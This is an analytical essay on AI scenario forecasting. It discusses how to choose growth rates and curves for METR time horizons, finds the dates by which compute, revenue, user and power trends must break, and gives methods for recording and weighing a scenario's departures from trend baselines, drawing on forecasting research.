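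Differences in doubling time compound quickly. Over 24 months, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 11 (2^(24/7)), while a four-month doubling time multiplies it by 64 (2^(24/4)).

| Growth rate | Doubling time | Growth over 24 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's original long-run estimate | 7 months | 11-fold |
| METR's revised tasks, 2019–2025 | 196 days | 13-fold |
| AI Futures Project before April 2026 | 5.5 months | 21-fold |
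| Lifland, April 2026 | 4.5 months | 40-fold |
| METR's revised tasks, since 2023 | 131 days | 48-fold |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | 4 months | 64-fold |

A scenario with 64-fold growth over two years needs no explanation if the baseline doubles every four months. If the baseline doubles every seven months, the scenario ends at almost six times the baseline's level and needs an argument for the acceleration. A scenario with 11-fold growth over the same period matches the seven-month baseline but is a severe slowdown relative to the four-month one.

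Longer periods give steadier estimates. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, argues that forecasters should estimate the long-term curve rather than the current growth rate. Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, also had stretches above and below its trend. Titotal's advice is good as long as the same process produced all the data. If developers changed how they train models in 2024, the results from 2019 may describe a process that no longer exists.

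*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast that stayed close to the long-run trend. In January 2026 the best measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for faster growth and guessed 24 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. That one measurement was weak evidence about the trend, since its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra acknowledges the noise but still considers the forecast much too conservative.

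Shorter periods leave more room for choice. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. An author could take any of the three from the same chart. Because so few models are released each year, a single impressive release can distort the trend most over the shortest period.

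Changing to another series doesn't avoid the problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), it found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. An author extending Anthropic's ECI scores would have to decide whether to use the newer rate. Outsiders can't easily check that rate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

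### Which curve to draw

The growth rate alone doesn't determine what happens next. Growth could stay exponential, become superexponential, or slow down. S-shaped growth starts out almost exponential and levels off as it approaches a ceiling. In damped growth, each month adds a fixed fraction of the doublings added the month before.

The table gives an invented example of each. All four start at 1 with a doubling time of about four months.

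| Curve | After 8 months | After 24 months | After 48 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | 4.0 | 64 | 4,096 |
| S-shaped, with a ceiling of 100 | 3.9 | 40 | 98 |
| Damped, each month adding 95% as many doublings as the last | 3.0 | 10 | 20 |
| Superexponential, each doubling 5% shorter than the last | 4.2 | 124 | about 240,000 |

After eight months, the highest curve is only 1.4 times the lowest. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 12, so a single measurement that imprecise could not distinguish the curves. After four years, however, they imply very different scenarios.

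titotal showed that the same thing happens with real data. METR's chart then had only eleven points, and titotal fitted two superexponential curves to it, each with three adjustable parameters. One was the kind used in AI 2027, whose doubling times shrink by a fixed percentage. The other was a formula of titotal's own. Both fitted the past closely, with a negligible difference between them. But the AI 2027 type of curve reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, when the other predicted a horizon of a few months.

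Later data did not settle which curve to use. In early 2026, Moss fitted four curves to METR's revised results (exponential, quadratic, power-law and saturating) and found that they fitted about equally well. On average, the exponential curve reached a 50% horizon of one month in September 2028, and the quadratic curve, which is superexponential, reached it in November 2027. For tasks that would take a person 125 years, the dates were July 2032 for the exponential and December 2029 for the quadratic. The saturating curve almost never reached either horizon. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date, but fitting it to the data did not change the date assumed at the start.

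A close fit is therefore weak support for any one curve. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) notes that METR reported an R² of 0.98 for its exponential trend, meaning the trend accounts for 98 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. METR took this as strong evidence of exponential growth. The fit is strong evidence that the horizon has grown a great deal and fairly regularly, but other curves can fit the same data just as well.

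S-shaped curves are also hard to fit because an author usually has to guess the ceiling. titotal fitted one to AI scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, which implied that scores had already almost stopped rising. titotal did not believe this result, and argues that one can rarely estimate a ceiling from data alone until growth has clearly begun to slow. The AI 2027 forecasters assumed a ceiling of 2.0 and found that anything from 1.75 to 2.25 made little difference to when AIs would score 1.5, though with a ceiling of 1.4 AIs would never reach that score.

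The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the general form of this problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain future date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. The same observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two statements imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date. Likewise, METR's data fit "the horizon doubles every four months" exactly as well as "the horizon doubles every four months until 2028 and then stops". Calling the first statement simpler doesn't help much, since simplicity depends on the vocabulary (or, for a trend, on the scale). Goodman's answer was that people should prefer terms they have long used in successful predictions. A scenario writer can similarly look at how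 comparable trends have behaved, and at what is causing this one.

### Do damped trends apply to AI?

Forecasting research offers one record of how trends behave. In 1985 Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie published a method that assumes a trend will gradually weaken. Its forecast for h periods ahead is

latest level + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ) × latest trend,

where φ is usually between 0 and 1. If φ is 1, the trend continues in full. If φ is 0.9, the next period adds 90 percent of the latest trend, the one after it 81 percent, and so on. Gardner and McKenzie tested the method on 1,001 series from the first of the M-competitions, in which the statistician Spyros Makridakis and colleagues compared forecasting methods on data the methods had not seen. Damping improved accuracy over a straight-line trend, particularly for more distant forecasts.

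Later competitions supported this. In the fourth, held in 2018 with 100,000 series, the damped method had an average error of about 12.7 percent, compared with 13.8 percent for the same kind of method without damping. Forecasters now use damping as a standard benchmark for new methods.

The result is a good reason to be suspicious of long extrapolations, but it doesn't apply directly to AI. Most of the competition series came from business, economics and demography, and the forecasts went at most six years ahead for annual data and 18 months for monthly data. Damping helps most when a trend is erratic, but the time horizon's growth has been unusually regular. Its recent growth has also been faster than its long-run average, so damping the long-run trend in early 2025 would have produced a worse forecast than simply extending it.

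*METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post on METR's revised estimates, gives a more specific argument for damping the recent acceleration. It attributes the fast pace to the rapid scaling of reinforcement learning. Companies could increase spending on it very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but not once it makes up a sizable fraction of their compute. The post therefore predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's original report, in a passage that titotal quotes, similarly suggested that training AIs to act as agents might have been a one-time boost, after which growth would slow.

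This suggests damping the trend towards the long-run rate rather than towards zero. A standard damped forecast eventually levels off. In the invented example above, the total never exceeds about 27 times its starting value, and nothing in METR's data implies such a limit. An author could instead let the doubling time lengthen gradually from 131 days to 196, which assumes only that the recent acceleration fades. This would make a reasonable second baseline for scenarios that run more than a year or two ahead.

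### Fixing the choices in advance

An author who chooses a baseline after writing the story can usually find one that makes the story look like plain extrapolation. The forward rule therefore needs a procedure that comes before the writing:

1. Choose the series closest to what the scenario is about, and record its version and, for time horizons, the success rate.
2. State the first and last dates of the data, the growth rate they give and its confidence interval.
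3. Name the curve and give a reason for it other than its fit to past data.
4. Publish these choices with a date, and leave the old version available after any revision.
5. If the data do not decide between two reasonable choices, carry both baselines through the scenario and record departures from each.

The AI Futures Project already does some of this. It publishes its parameters, dates its forecasts and explains its revisions.

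Suppose a scenario begins in February 2026 with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and reaches 500 hours two years later. Extending METR's trend since 2023 gives about 570 hours, so on that baseline the scenario contains no departure. Extending the 2019–2025 trend gives about 160 hours, which puts the scenario about 11 months ahead of that trend. The author would report both results and explain why the faster growth should last. A horizon of 5,000 hours would be far above both baselines, so the author would have to defend it as a departure from either one.

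## When the trends cannot all continue together

A baseline can contradict itself even when its author has chosen each series carefully. Each trend may be a fair extrapolation of its own data, but together they may imply that by some year OpenAI will have more users than there are people, or that two companies will run more chips than the world has made. From that year on, at least one of the conflicting trends must break.

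The date is easy to estimate. If a quantity stands at Q, multiplies by g each year and cannot exceed a limit L, it reaches the limit after

t = ln(L/Q) / ln(g)

years. If the limit also grows, by a factor of h a year, g/h takes the place of g. The limit doesn't have to be exact. Halving a fixed limit brings the date forward by only one doubling time.

### Users and revenue

In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users in late September 2026, which looks like 50% growth in a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have more weekly users than there are people in the world (about 8.3 billion) by around the middle of 2031. If only half of humanity will ever use such products weekly, the trend can continue only until autumn 2029.

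But the first figure counts ChatGPT users and the second counts users of all OpenAI's products. ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, according to CTV News, and close to 1 billion at the end of July, according to The Information. If that growth of about 1.3 times a year continued, the number of users would reach the world's population around 2034. Combining the two definitions in one series makes that date three years earlier, only because OpenAI changed what it counts.

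Revenue is further from its limit but grows faster. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). If that revenue triples every year, while world output starts at about $120 trillion and grows 5 percent a year in money terms, it passes world output in just under seven years, in spring 2033. Revenue could exceed world output, because it includes money that a company passes on to its suppliers, but a limit twice as high would add only about eight months.

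Anthropic's revenue has been growing tenfold a year, not just tripling. If it kept growing at that rate from the figure of about $65 billion that Todd gives for September 2026, it would exceed world output by itself around the start of 2030.

Two trends can also conflict before either reaches its own limit. In mid-2031, when OpenAI's user count would match the world's population, the two companies' revenue would be about $24 trillion if it kept tripling. That is around $2,900 for every person alive, and about a sixth of world output. A scenario that extends both trends that far describes an economic transformation, even if it mentions only "continued growth".

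### Compute at the leading companies

Compute trends come into conflict sooner. Juniewicz and You (2026) found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

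The stock of installed chips, which sales add to, has grown faster than sales have. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. An author could reasonably extrapolate either series, but not both together. The table starts with one unit of capacity, which triples in 2025, and ignores chips that wear out.

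| Year | Added if sales grow 2.5× a year | Total at year's end | Growth of total | Additions needed to keep tripling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 2 | 3 | 3.0× | 2 |
| 2026 | 5 | 8 | 2.7× | 6 |
| 2027 | 12.5 | 20.5 | 2.6× | 18 |
| 2028 | 31.3 | 51.8 | 2.5× | 54 |

The growth rate of world computing capacity falls towards that of sales. In a scenario where capacity still triples in 2028, chip makers would have to sell about 1.7 times as much computing power that year as they would on the sales trend.

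The leading AI companies' compute has grown faster than the world's total, so their share has risen. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran smaller developers' models, open-weight models (which anyone can download) and the systems that choose what people see on social media. In Epoch AI's illustration, the two companies start with 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's supply triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five.

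That illustration dates from May 2026. If the world's supply grows only 2.5-fold a year, in line with the later sales figures, the two companies would have half of it by spring 2028 and all of it by autumn 2029. Their share would probably become harder to increase well before that, since other companies hold much of the existing capacity under long contracts.

Some conflicts between trends are too distant to matter for most scenarios. The size of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, while new capacity worldwide doubles every nine months. If both trends continued, one site would eventually contain every AI chip on Earth. But the largest site now holds only a few percent of the total, so the conflict is more than a decade away.

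### Power, chips and money

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be feasible by 2030. In its estimates, power would be the first constraint, followed by chip manufacturing. The Decoder reported the study's estimate that manufacturers could supply chips equivalent to 100 million Nvidia H100s for training by 2030, enough for a run of 9 × 10²⁹ operations.

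Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If fivefold growth continued from Grok 4's release in July 2025, training runs would reach the power-limited figure in early 2029, a year before Epoch AI's date, and the chip-limited figure in early 2030. *Epoch impact report 2025* summarises a later Epoch AI study, which found that the bottlenecks to continuing the trend until 2030 could probably all be overcome. The study did not extend that judgement to the following decade.

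Horton (2026), in *AI is going to run out of power*, extends Epoch AI's projection that American AI data centres would grow from 5 gigawatts in 2025 to 50 in 2030. At the same pace, they would need 500 gigawatts by 2035, more electricity than all American customers now buy.

Even the 2030 figure may not fit with the rest of a baseline. Growth from 5 to 50 gigawatts is about 1.6 times a year, so for compute to grow 2.5 times a year, computing per watt must also grow about 1.6 times a year. OpenAI tripled its power capacity in both 2024 and 2025, which Epoch AI converts into roughly fourfold annual growth in compute, or only 1.3 times per watt. If that lower rate applied generally and America kept its share of the world's chips, its AI data centres would need about 115 gigawatts in 2030. An author who includes both the power and compute trends has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that chip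 efficiency will improve faster than it did at OpenAI.

Money is a softer limit. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle have been increasing their capital spending by about 70 percent a year, while their operating cash flow grows about 23 percent. If those trends continue, spending will overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. Spending could continue past that point because companies can borrow or sell shares, as Alphabet recently did to raise $85 billion. But the companies could no longer pay for everything out of current earnings, and few AI scenarios include that in the baseline.

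Financial analysts expect the spending trend to break. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending of $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then almost no growth to 2030. If spending grew 70 percent a year from 2026, it would reach about $6.5 trillion in 2030, more than 4 percent of world output. A scenario writer who uses the consensus figure as "the trend" is therefore assuming that growth will slow.

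### Why capabilities sped up when chip growth slowed

These limits matter for capabilities only if capabilities depend on compute, and recent trends seem to be evidence against that. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that growth in new computing capacity has dropped from its 2023 pace, but ECI scores have risen faster since developers introduced reasoning models in late 2024.

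World chip sales are a poor measure of what goes into the best models. OpenAI's compute kept growing about fourfold a year through 2024 and 2025 because its share of the world's chips was rising. Companies also devoted a growing part of their training compute to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that better methods and data make a model of given performance about three times cheaper to develop each year.

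Raw computing power also understates what newer chips can do. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents had grown nearly twice as much as compute, which rose 2.6-fold.

The capability trend has depended partly on sources of growth that will run out. OpenAI and Anthropic's share of the world's compute cannot grow past 100%, and early in 2025 leading developers said they could keep up their pace of scaling reinforcement learning for only a year or two. Better algorithms and chip designs have no such ceiling.

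### Holding inputs or outputs fixed

An author can fix the inputs to AI progress, such as compute and spending, and work out what capabilities follow. Or the author can fix the outputs, such as time horizons and ECI scores, and work out what inputs would produce them. An author who fixes both assumes that the relationship between them never changes.

Suppose a leading company's training compute grows fivefold a year and better methods contribute another factor of three, so its effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Once the company's share of the world's chips stops rising, its training compute grows only 2.5-fold a year.

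- **Inputs fixed.** Effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year, which is about three-quarters as many doublings. If time horizons keep their current relationship to effective compute, their doubling time lengthens from 131 days to about 176.
- **Outputs fixed.** Time horizons keep doubling every 131 days, so better methods have to contribute a factor of six each year instead of three. That is a trend break in algorithmic progress.

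The second version may be harder to achieve than the arithmetic suggests. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasting model to reflect that a company has to train a new AI model before it benefits from most software improvements. This made very fast takeoffs less likely in their forecasts. Slower compute growth could therefore also delay the algorithmic gains that are supposed to make up for it.

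For a scenario covering the next year or two, it seems better to hold outputs on trend. Someone who had lowered a capability forecast in 2024 because chip sales were slowing would have moved it in the wrong direction. Holding inputs on trend is safer for later years, after the reserves have run out. It is also the only sensible choice in a scenario about a policy such as chip export controls, because holding capabilities on trend assumes that the controls will not affect them.

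### Finding where the baseline ends

The forward rule needs one more step between choosing the trends and writing the scenario:

1. For each line, write down what limits it, including any larger total that it belongs to, and calculate when it gets there.
2. Set aside limits that people can get round without breaking any line in the baseline, as companies can by borrowing.
3. Take the earliest remaining date, and say which trend gives way first and why.
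4. End the baseline at the date beyond which every continuation contains a break.

The table applies the first step to the trends above.

| Line | Growth a year | Limit | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute | 4× (world 2.5×) | Half the world's AI compute | Spring 2028 |
| The same | 4× (world 2.5×) | All the world's AI compute | Autumn 2029 |
| Largest training run | 5× | 2 × 10²⁹ operations | Early 2029 |
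| Anthropic's revenue | 10× | World output | Start of 2030 |
| OpenAI's weekly users | 1.5× | World population | Mid-2031 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue | 3× | World output | Spring 2033 |
| American AI data-centre power | 1.6× | All current US electricity sales | 2035 |

A baseline can extend all these trends only until 2028 or 2029. After that, either growth in the leading companies' compute slows to the world's rate, or chip production speeds up. The slowdown looks more likely, because new supply takes so long to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates a lead time of about two years for a major upgrade to a chip factory and four to five years for Meta's Hyperion data centre. The capacity needed to speed up production in 2028 would therefore have to be under construction already. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that training compute will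 grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029.

Epoch AI expects progress to continue past that point, since chips will keep improving and even flat spending adds to the stock of chips for years. But it calculates that quadrupling the leading companies' compute after they run out of room would require capital spending to more than double every year. Even doubling every year would take spending from $1 trillion in 2027 to $16 trillion in 2031, about a tenth of world output. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI has begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

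Sometimes the price trend breaks first. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that demand for tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) grows about tenfold a year at a fixed price and model size, while the capacity to produce them grows 3.4-fold. Use cannot exceed production, so Epoch AI expects large models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones. Companies can also ration access, and Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes how Anthropic made subscribers use up their limits faster at peak hours. An author who extends only the trend in total tokens would miss this break, because cheap models could keep the total on trend while access to the best models fell behind.

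The baseline's end date also depends on which trends the author includes. Without the two companies' compute and the largest training runs, the baseline in the table lasts until about 2030, when Anthropic's tenfold growth becomes impossible. Replacing that growth trend with the slower combined revenue trend extends the baseline to 2031. A scenario that runs to 2035 goes past all of these dates, so every version of it must depart from at least one trend.

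## Recording and weighing departures

A scenario that runs past 2029 has to depart from the baseline at some point, and many shorter ones do so on purpose. Once the author has set the baseline, they still have to record each departure so that a reader can check it, and judge how hard each one is to believe.

### What to write down

For every departure, the author records six things:

1. the date when the scenario leaves the baseline
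2. the series that leaves it, with its unit
3. the baseline value on a stated date
4. the scenario's value on the same date
5. the cause that the author offers
6. whether the departure is new or follows from an earlier one and, if it follows, by what mechanism

The sixth entry needs to explain how the earlier departure causes this one. "Adoption slows because of the chip shortage" names the earlier departure but gives no mechanism. Readers could dispute a mechanism such as "Companies short of chips raise their prices, and a third of small customers cancel."

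An event such as a new law gets a line even if it doesn't affect any measured series, with "no law" as the baseline value. If two departures affect the same series, the author measures the later one from the level the earlier one implies. For example, if the time horizon jumps to four times its baseline value in 2027 and then grows at the old rate, it will still be four times the baseline in 2028, but this doesn't count as a second departure.

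### Why a plain count fails

Counting departures is the simplest way to weigh them, but the count depends on how the author divides up the story. Suppose an AI company automates its own research. One author might record a single departure, "AI research speeds up threefold in 2028." Another might record the same story as five: AI writes the code, chooses the experiments, runs them, replaces some of the staff and brings the next release forward. An author who expects readers to count will be tempted to merge departures to lower the total.

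Counting only new departures solves part of the problem, since four of the five lines follow from the first. But it gives authors a reason to call every later departure a consequence of an earlier one. A count also leaves out size, so a model released a month late counts as much as a tenfold jump in what models can do.

### Size relative to normal forecast error

Trend forecasts are always somewhat wrong, so one way to measure a departure's size is to compare it with the usual error. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how that error grows the further ahead one forecasts, and tested the result on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and milk.

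They modelled each technology as a random walk with drift. Every year the logarithm of the cost changes by a constant amount (the drift) plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so a bad year moves the starting point for every later year. The same model works for a quantity that grows, with the sign of the drift reversed.

A forecast from this model can go wrong in two ways. If yearly shocks have a typical size of K, the shocks of the next t years add K²t to the variance of the forecast. The forecaster also has to estimate the drift from m past yearly changes, which leaves a typical error of K/√m in each year's growth. Over t years that error adds up to Kt/√m, and its square, K²t²/m, is the second part of the variance. The normal error is the square root of the sum:

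error ≈ K × √(t + t²/m).

The normal error is in natural logarithms, where 0.69 means a factor of two. With K = 0.4, five years of data and a forecast two years ahead, the normal error is 0.4 × √(2 + 4/5) ≈ 0.67. A scenario value four times the trend is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 above the trend in logarithms, or about 2.1 normal errors.

The table shows how the same fourfold excess becomes less remarkable as the forecast gets longer.

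| Years ahead | Normal error (natural log) | The same as a factor | Fourfold excess, in normal errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.44 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 1.26 | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 2.19 | 8.9 | 0.6 |

Under a normal distribution, a result at least 2.1 errors above the trend would have about a 2 percent chance. But the forecaster also has to estimate K, and with only five yearly changes the estimate is poor. Farmer and Lafond show that the errors then follow Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails, so the chance rises to about 5 percent.

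To test the formula, they took each possible past date, fitted the trend to the five most recent changes before it and compared the forecast with what happened. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula implies, but they were larger because years of unusually fast or slow progress tended to come in runs. Correcting for this raises the normal error in the example from 0.67 to about 0.79, so the fourfold excess is only about 1.8 times the normal error.

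Some of the 53 cost trends broke during the period. Farmer and Lafond didn't model these breaks separately, but their test includes the forecasts that failed because of them, so the measured errors reflect ordinary breaks. However, the test favors trend extrapolation because they started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster in the past could not have known which ones to drop. AI scenario writers also extend series that have grown quickly so far, and they can't tell yet which ones won't keep growing.

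The choice of K matters more than any of these refinements. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster were also more erratic, and they fitted two lines to this relationship. If the time horizon doubles every 131 days, one line implies a K of about 0.8 and the other about 1.5. With a K of 0.8, the fourfold excess after two years is only about one normal error. Both figures are doubtful, since the time horizon has grown more than twice as fast as the fastest technology in the data (DNA sequencing) and its growth has been unusually regular. Farmer and Lafond also tested costs, not capabilities. An author should estimate K from the series itself and publish it with the baseline, but should expect only a rough estimate from seven years of data.

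Another forecasting method is a weaker check on a trend extrapolation than it seems. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts that extend a trend over time with forecasts from Wright's law, under which costs fall as total production grows. When one method was badly wrong, the other was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

### Improbability in bits

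Size in normal errors has two gaps. It can't weigh an event that has no series, such as a coup, and adding up the sizes of several departures makes little sense when one of them caused the rest. Probability can deal with both. If a departure has probability p, its improbability in bits is

−log₂ p.

A departure with a 50 percent chance counts as 1 bit, one with a 10 percent chance as 3.3 bits, and one with a 1 percent chance as 6.6 bits.

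Probabilities multiply, so bits add. Three independent departures with a 10 percent chance each have a joint probability of 0.1 percent, or 10 bits. If they are not independent, the author has to use the chance of each departure given the ones before it:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Suppose a scenario includes a chip shortage and a slowdown in AI companies' revenue, each with a 10 percent chance on its own. The probability of both happening depends on how the shortage affects revenue.

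| Link between the two | Chance of a slowdown, given a shortage | Chance of both | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10% | 1% | 6.6 |
| Companies have to turn customers away | 80% | 8% | 3.6 |
| Scarcity lets companies raise prices | 2% | 0.2% | 9.0 |

The scenario is forty times as likely in the middle row as in the last. This difference is why the record has to show whether a departure is new, and why the mechanism matters. A reader who expects the shortage to raise prices will disagree with one who expects it to drive customers away, although both accept the shortage.

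Splitting or merging lines is also pointless when departures are measured in bits, because the total stays the same. In the middle row, the shortage adds 3.3 bits and the slowdown another 0.3. If an author merges them into "a chip shortage cuts revenue", that single line has a probability of 8 percent and adds the same 3.6 bits.

Bit counts can mislead, because adding detail always adds bits. If an event could happen in any month of 2028 with equal chance, placing it in March adds 3.6 bits more than placing it somewhere in the year, although the story is no more extreme. The author should therefore estimate the chance of a broad version, such as "at least fourfold above trend by the end of 2028". Staying on the baseline also adds bits. The twelve trends in the earlier example, each with a 90 percent chance of continuing, add 1.8 bits in total, and breaking a trend that probably won't last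 adds fewer bits than continuing it.

Choosing the probabilities is harder. An author can take them from the distribution of forecast errors, from how often comparable trends have broken, or from the independent judgements of several people. In the fourfold example, the 5 percent tail chance gives 4.3 bits, but that figure applies only to a jump with no known cause. The chance would be far higher for someone who knew of a much better training method, and lower for someone who knew of a coming chip shortage.

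Guesses at small probabilities are unreliable. The difference between 5 percent and 1 percent is 2.3 bits, and few people could justify choosing one figure over the other. So bits are best for comparing scenarios that cover the same series in similar detail, where many of the same errors affect both totals. A departure's size in normal errors is better for deciding which departures need the longest argument. The plain count is mainly useful for checking the record. If two readers count the departures in a scenario separately and get different numbers, either the list or the story is unclear.

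### Trend impact analysis

Forecasters have combined a baseline with a list of events for about fifty years. The American futurist Theodore Gordon developed trend impact analysis in the 1970s to deal with unexpected events, according to Roland Berger's *A brief history of predicting the unpredictable*. When Gordon died, The Millennium Project (2024) wrote that he had contributed more to the methods of futures research than anyone else, and the Society of Actuaries' *Applied Futurism* lists trend impact analysis among its tools. The method has five steps:

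1. Fit a curve to past data and extend it. This is the surprise-free baseline.
2. List events that could push the series off the curve and whose effects are not already in the data, usually by asking experts.
3. Estimate the chance that each event will have happened by each future year.
4. Estimate each event's effect: how long the series takes to respond, when the effect peaks and how large it is then, and when it settles and at what level.
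5. Combine the events with the baseline, either by multiplying each effect by its probability and adding the results, or by having a computer draw many random futures and report the range.

Suppose the baseline for computing capacity in 2030 is 100 units. Stricter export controls have a 40 percent chance and would remove 30 units. A better chip design has a 20 percent chance and would add 50. If the two events are independent and their effects add, there are four possible outcomes.

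| What happens | Chance | Capacity in 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 48% | 100 |
| Controls only | 32% | 70 |
| Better chips only | 12% | 150 |
| Both | 8% | 120 |

The expected value is 100 − 0.4 × 30 + 0.2 × 50 = 98. This is almost the baseline, even though capacity has a 52 percent chance of departing from it, and no row has a value of 98. A planner who needs one number may want the average, but a scenario writer has to choose a row, describe how it happens and state how likely it is.

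Gordon's fourth step is worth adopting because a date and a pair of values don't show whether a departure fades or lasts. A strike at a chip factory might cut output for two months but have no effect a year later, so it wouldn't be a trend break. A new export law might cause a trend break by lowering the trend permanently, even if it has no effect for the first six months while companies use up their stocks.

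Adding up separate effects gives the wrong total when the events influence each other, for instance if export controls push companies to design better chips. Gordon's *Cross-Impact Method* (1994) describes a companion technique in which experts also estimate how each event would change the chances of the others. These estimates provide the conditional probabilities needed for the calculation in bits. Ten events require ninety such estimates, which is one reason to limit an AI scenario's list to departures that matter.

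### Which adjustments improve forecasts

There is a lot of data on whether departures from a baseline improve forecasts, though it comes from shops and factories. Many companies use software to extrapolate each product's sales. Managers then change some of the figures because they know about a promotion, a lost customer or a coming heatwave, or just because a figure looks wrong.

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. At three of them, managers' changes to the forecasts improved accuracy on average. Larger changes tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Raising a forecast was much less likely to help than lowering it.

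An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), shows how often managers at those three manufacturers moved the forecast in the right direction. "Small" and "large" mean below and above the median size.

| Direction of the change | Small changes | Large changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Upward | 55% right | 74% right |
| Downward | 63% right | 79% right |

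For small upward changes, the managers did little better than a coin toss. About a third of all upward changes went in the wrong direction, and nearly another third went in the right direction but too far. Bad timing doesn't seem to explain the mistakes. If sales had merely risen a month later than expected, the next month's change should usually have been right. But after a change in the wrong direction, a third of the next ones were wrong too.

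Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, measured how much the optimism hurt accuracy. The managers' changes to forecasts at the three manufacturers reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. If the managers had been allowed only to lower forecasts, the reduction would have been more than 20 points.

At the fourth company, a retailer, upward changes raised the average error from 32 to 65 percent. The retailer's staff were often estimating how much stock would be enough in all but the most extreme weeks, rather than likely sales, and they called that a forecast. Similarly, some scenario writers describe a future that they think has a one-in-ten chance, and readers take it for the writer's best guess. The record should show whether a scenario is the writer's best guess or a less likely possibility.

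Later evidence is less encouraging. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically helped for only just over half of the products. Large downward adjustments again did best. They found little sign that managers made good use of information the software lacked, and managers often seemed to react to irrelevant cues.

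The finding about size is easy to misapply to AI scenarios. Fildes and Goodwin think large changes did well because senior managers will notice if one goes wrong, so people make them only with good information. Scenario writers are under less pressure of this kind, and a tenfold jump may even win them more readers. The safer conclusion is that an author should drop small changes that have no particular information behind them. As for direction, the managers' colleagues wanted higher sales, whereas people who write about AI may hope for fast progress, fear it or have a reputation for doubting it. Cotra's forecast for 2026 was already faster than the long-run trend and still looked too slow within weeks. An author should be most suspicious of departures in the direction they would like to be right about.

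### Broken legs

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic account of when to overrule a formula. In a 1954 book, he compared experts' predictions about people with those of simple statistical rules, and the rules generally did at least as well. But he made an exception for cases where a forecaster knows a fact that the formula has no variable for, the fact is certain, and its effect is obvious. For example, if a formula gives a high chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, a sensible forecaster would ignore it after learning that the professor has just broken a leg.

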